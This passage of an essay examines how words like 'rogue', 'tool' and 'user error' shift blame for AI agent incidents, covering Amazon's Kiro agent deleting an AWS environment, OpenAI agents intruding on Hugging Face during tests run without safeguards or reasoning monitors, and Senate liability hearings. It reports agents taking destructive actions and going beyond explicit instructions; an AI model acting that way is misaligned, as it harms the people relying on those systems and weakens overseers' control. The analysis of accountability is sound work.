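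Anthropic had a commercial reason to prefer its version. A company that blames a badly configured test can accept responsibility and still protect its product, because it doesn't have to admit that the model it sells behaved badly.

Researchers have measured how human-like the language about AI is, but not how that language affects who gets blamed. Myra Cheng and colleagues' *AnthroScore* (2024) hides the name of a technology in a sentence and uses a language model to estimate whether "he" or "she" would fit the gap better than "it". The study found more human-like wording in news headlines than in the research papers they covered. Ibrahim and Cheng's *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* (2025) analysed hundreds of thousands of computer science papers and found that human-like terms had become more common in work on language models.

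News coverage of road accidents provides a closer parallel. Kelcie Ralph and colleagues (2019) examined 200 American local news reports of crashes involving pedestrians and cyclists. Journalists often wrote that a car, not a driver, had hit someone, and the reports tended to shift blame from drivers to the people they hit.

Nobody seems to have published a similar count for the AI incidents of 2026. A useful one would compare reports of the same intrusion and check whether those with "rogue" in the headline were less likely to mention that OpenAI had restarted its tests or left its reasoning monitors off. Without that comparison, a few headlines can show that journalists used the word, but not that using it led them to leave out what the company did.

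### Amazon and Kiro

Amazon, by contrast, blamed a person and defended its software. In early 2026 the Financial Times reported that an AI coding agent called Kiro had contributed to a 13-hour interruption at Amazon Web Services, the company's cloud business, in December 2025. The newspaper relied on four people familiar with the matter. According to GeekWire's summary of the report, engineers had let Kiro make changes, and it had selected "delete and recreate the environment" as the best course.

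Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI", and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual change. It said the interruption had affected only Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer had enquired about it. Amazon also called the newspaper's claim that a second event had affected its cloud business "entirely false". A spokesperson later told GeekWire that the second event had happened elsewhere in Amazon.

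Both accounts of the December interruption accept that the agent had more access than it should have had. They differ on what to call the cause, though the misconfigured access and the agent's decision could both be causes. Gizmodo quotes Amazon as calling it a "coincidence that AI tools were involved", and replies that a person could have made the same error but didn't. Amazon's better argument is that limiting access would have prevented the deletion, whether a person or an AI tool attempted it.

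"User error" is the weaker part of Amazon's explanation. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* reports that the tools had operator-level permissions and that nobody had to review their changes first. Amazon later required peer review for access to production systems. An individual engineer can't impose such a rule on the whole company, so Amazon, as the deployer, seems to have left out a safeguard. A senior employee told the Financial Times that the outages were "small but entirely foreseeable".

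Amazon was responsible to outsiders whichever label was used, because it built and deployed Kiro and employed the engineers who used it. But the label mattered for Kiro as a product. According to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, Amazon sells access to Kiro by subscription and had set a target of 80% weekly use among its own staff. Customers who hear "user error" may conclude that Kiro is safe with better engineers. Engadget also notes that Amazon had blamed a much larger outage in October on a bug in its automation software, so it was willing to blame software when no AI product was involved.

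### In defence of "rogue"

"Rogue" conveys that no human ordered the act, which "tool" and "user error" conceal. Even Cybernetic Forests' essay *Models Don't Go Rogue* accepts that nobody sat at a computer and said "go hack Hugging Face". The word needn't imply a mind, since people also speak of rogue waves. It describes the conduct of OpenAI's agents fairly accurately, because they went beyond an explicit instruction and some recognised that they were doing so.

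Cybernetic Forests objects that the word "rogue" hides human decisions, such as OpenAI's choice to run the tests without its usual safeguards. The essay exaggerates when it says OpenAI turned off all the safety mechanisms, since some agents still refused to take part. But OpenAI's later tests support the general argument. The models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during the same exercise could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and surrounding software used in ChatGPT. Whoever decides to leave out such protections therefore strongly influences whether an agent goes "rogue".

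In *Why we should anthropomorphize AI agents*, Goedecke replies that describing agents in human terms doesn't excuse anyone. If overenthusiastic interns at OpenAI had hacked Hugging Face, people would blame OpenAI even though interns have minds. He also thinks human terms make agents' behaviour easier to predict, because someone who expects agents to act somewhat like people will be less surprised when they divide up work, argue or refuse to cooperate.

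The comparison with interns suits employers, whom the law already holds liable for what their staff do on the job, but it is less useful for explaining how readers respond. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel retold the Hugging Face intrusion as the rise and fall of three agent "civilizations", with what Axios' *Making sense of anthropomorphic AI* (2026) calls "sprinkles of anthropomorphism". According to Gizmodo, the economist Christian Catalini replied that the story directed attention to "the wrong problem and the wrong solution", because laboratories in a race have an incentive to neglect security. A reader who accepts everything Goedecke says could still finish Patel's account knowing far more about the agents than about their managers.

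In Washington, at least, people who called the agents "rogue" still blamed their maker. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation of OpenAI in September and called its handling of agents that had "gone rogue" reckless. His subcommittee named its 30 September hearing "Rogue AI". At the hearing he said that "if you break it, you pay for it", according to Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*. Hawley said that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had declined an invitation to testify. *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reports that the bill Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the day after the hearing would cover those who operate agents as well as developers. In August, The National Interest's *When It Comes to AI, Why Is ‘Out of Control’ the Goal?*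 (2026) had also said that the agents "went rogue" and complained that OpenAI "took so little responsibility".

These examples are evidence against the claim that "rogue" always protects the company. They don't show that the word caused the pressure, because Hawley had read OpenAI's report, knew much more than someone who sees only a headline, and wanted new legislation anyway. Ferguson, who rejects the word, was investigating the same company.

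A speaker's choice of words may depend more on the remedy they want. Ferguson thinks existing consumer protection law should be tried first, and existing law already covers tools. Hawley wants new liability rules. The Office of Rep. Lieu's *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026) uses "went rogue" to argue for a new technical control. Paul Ohm is an exception, since he told Hawley's hearing that agents don't act independently of their creators but still asked Congress for strict liability.
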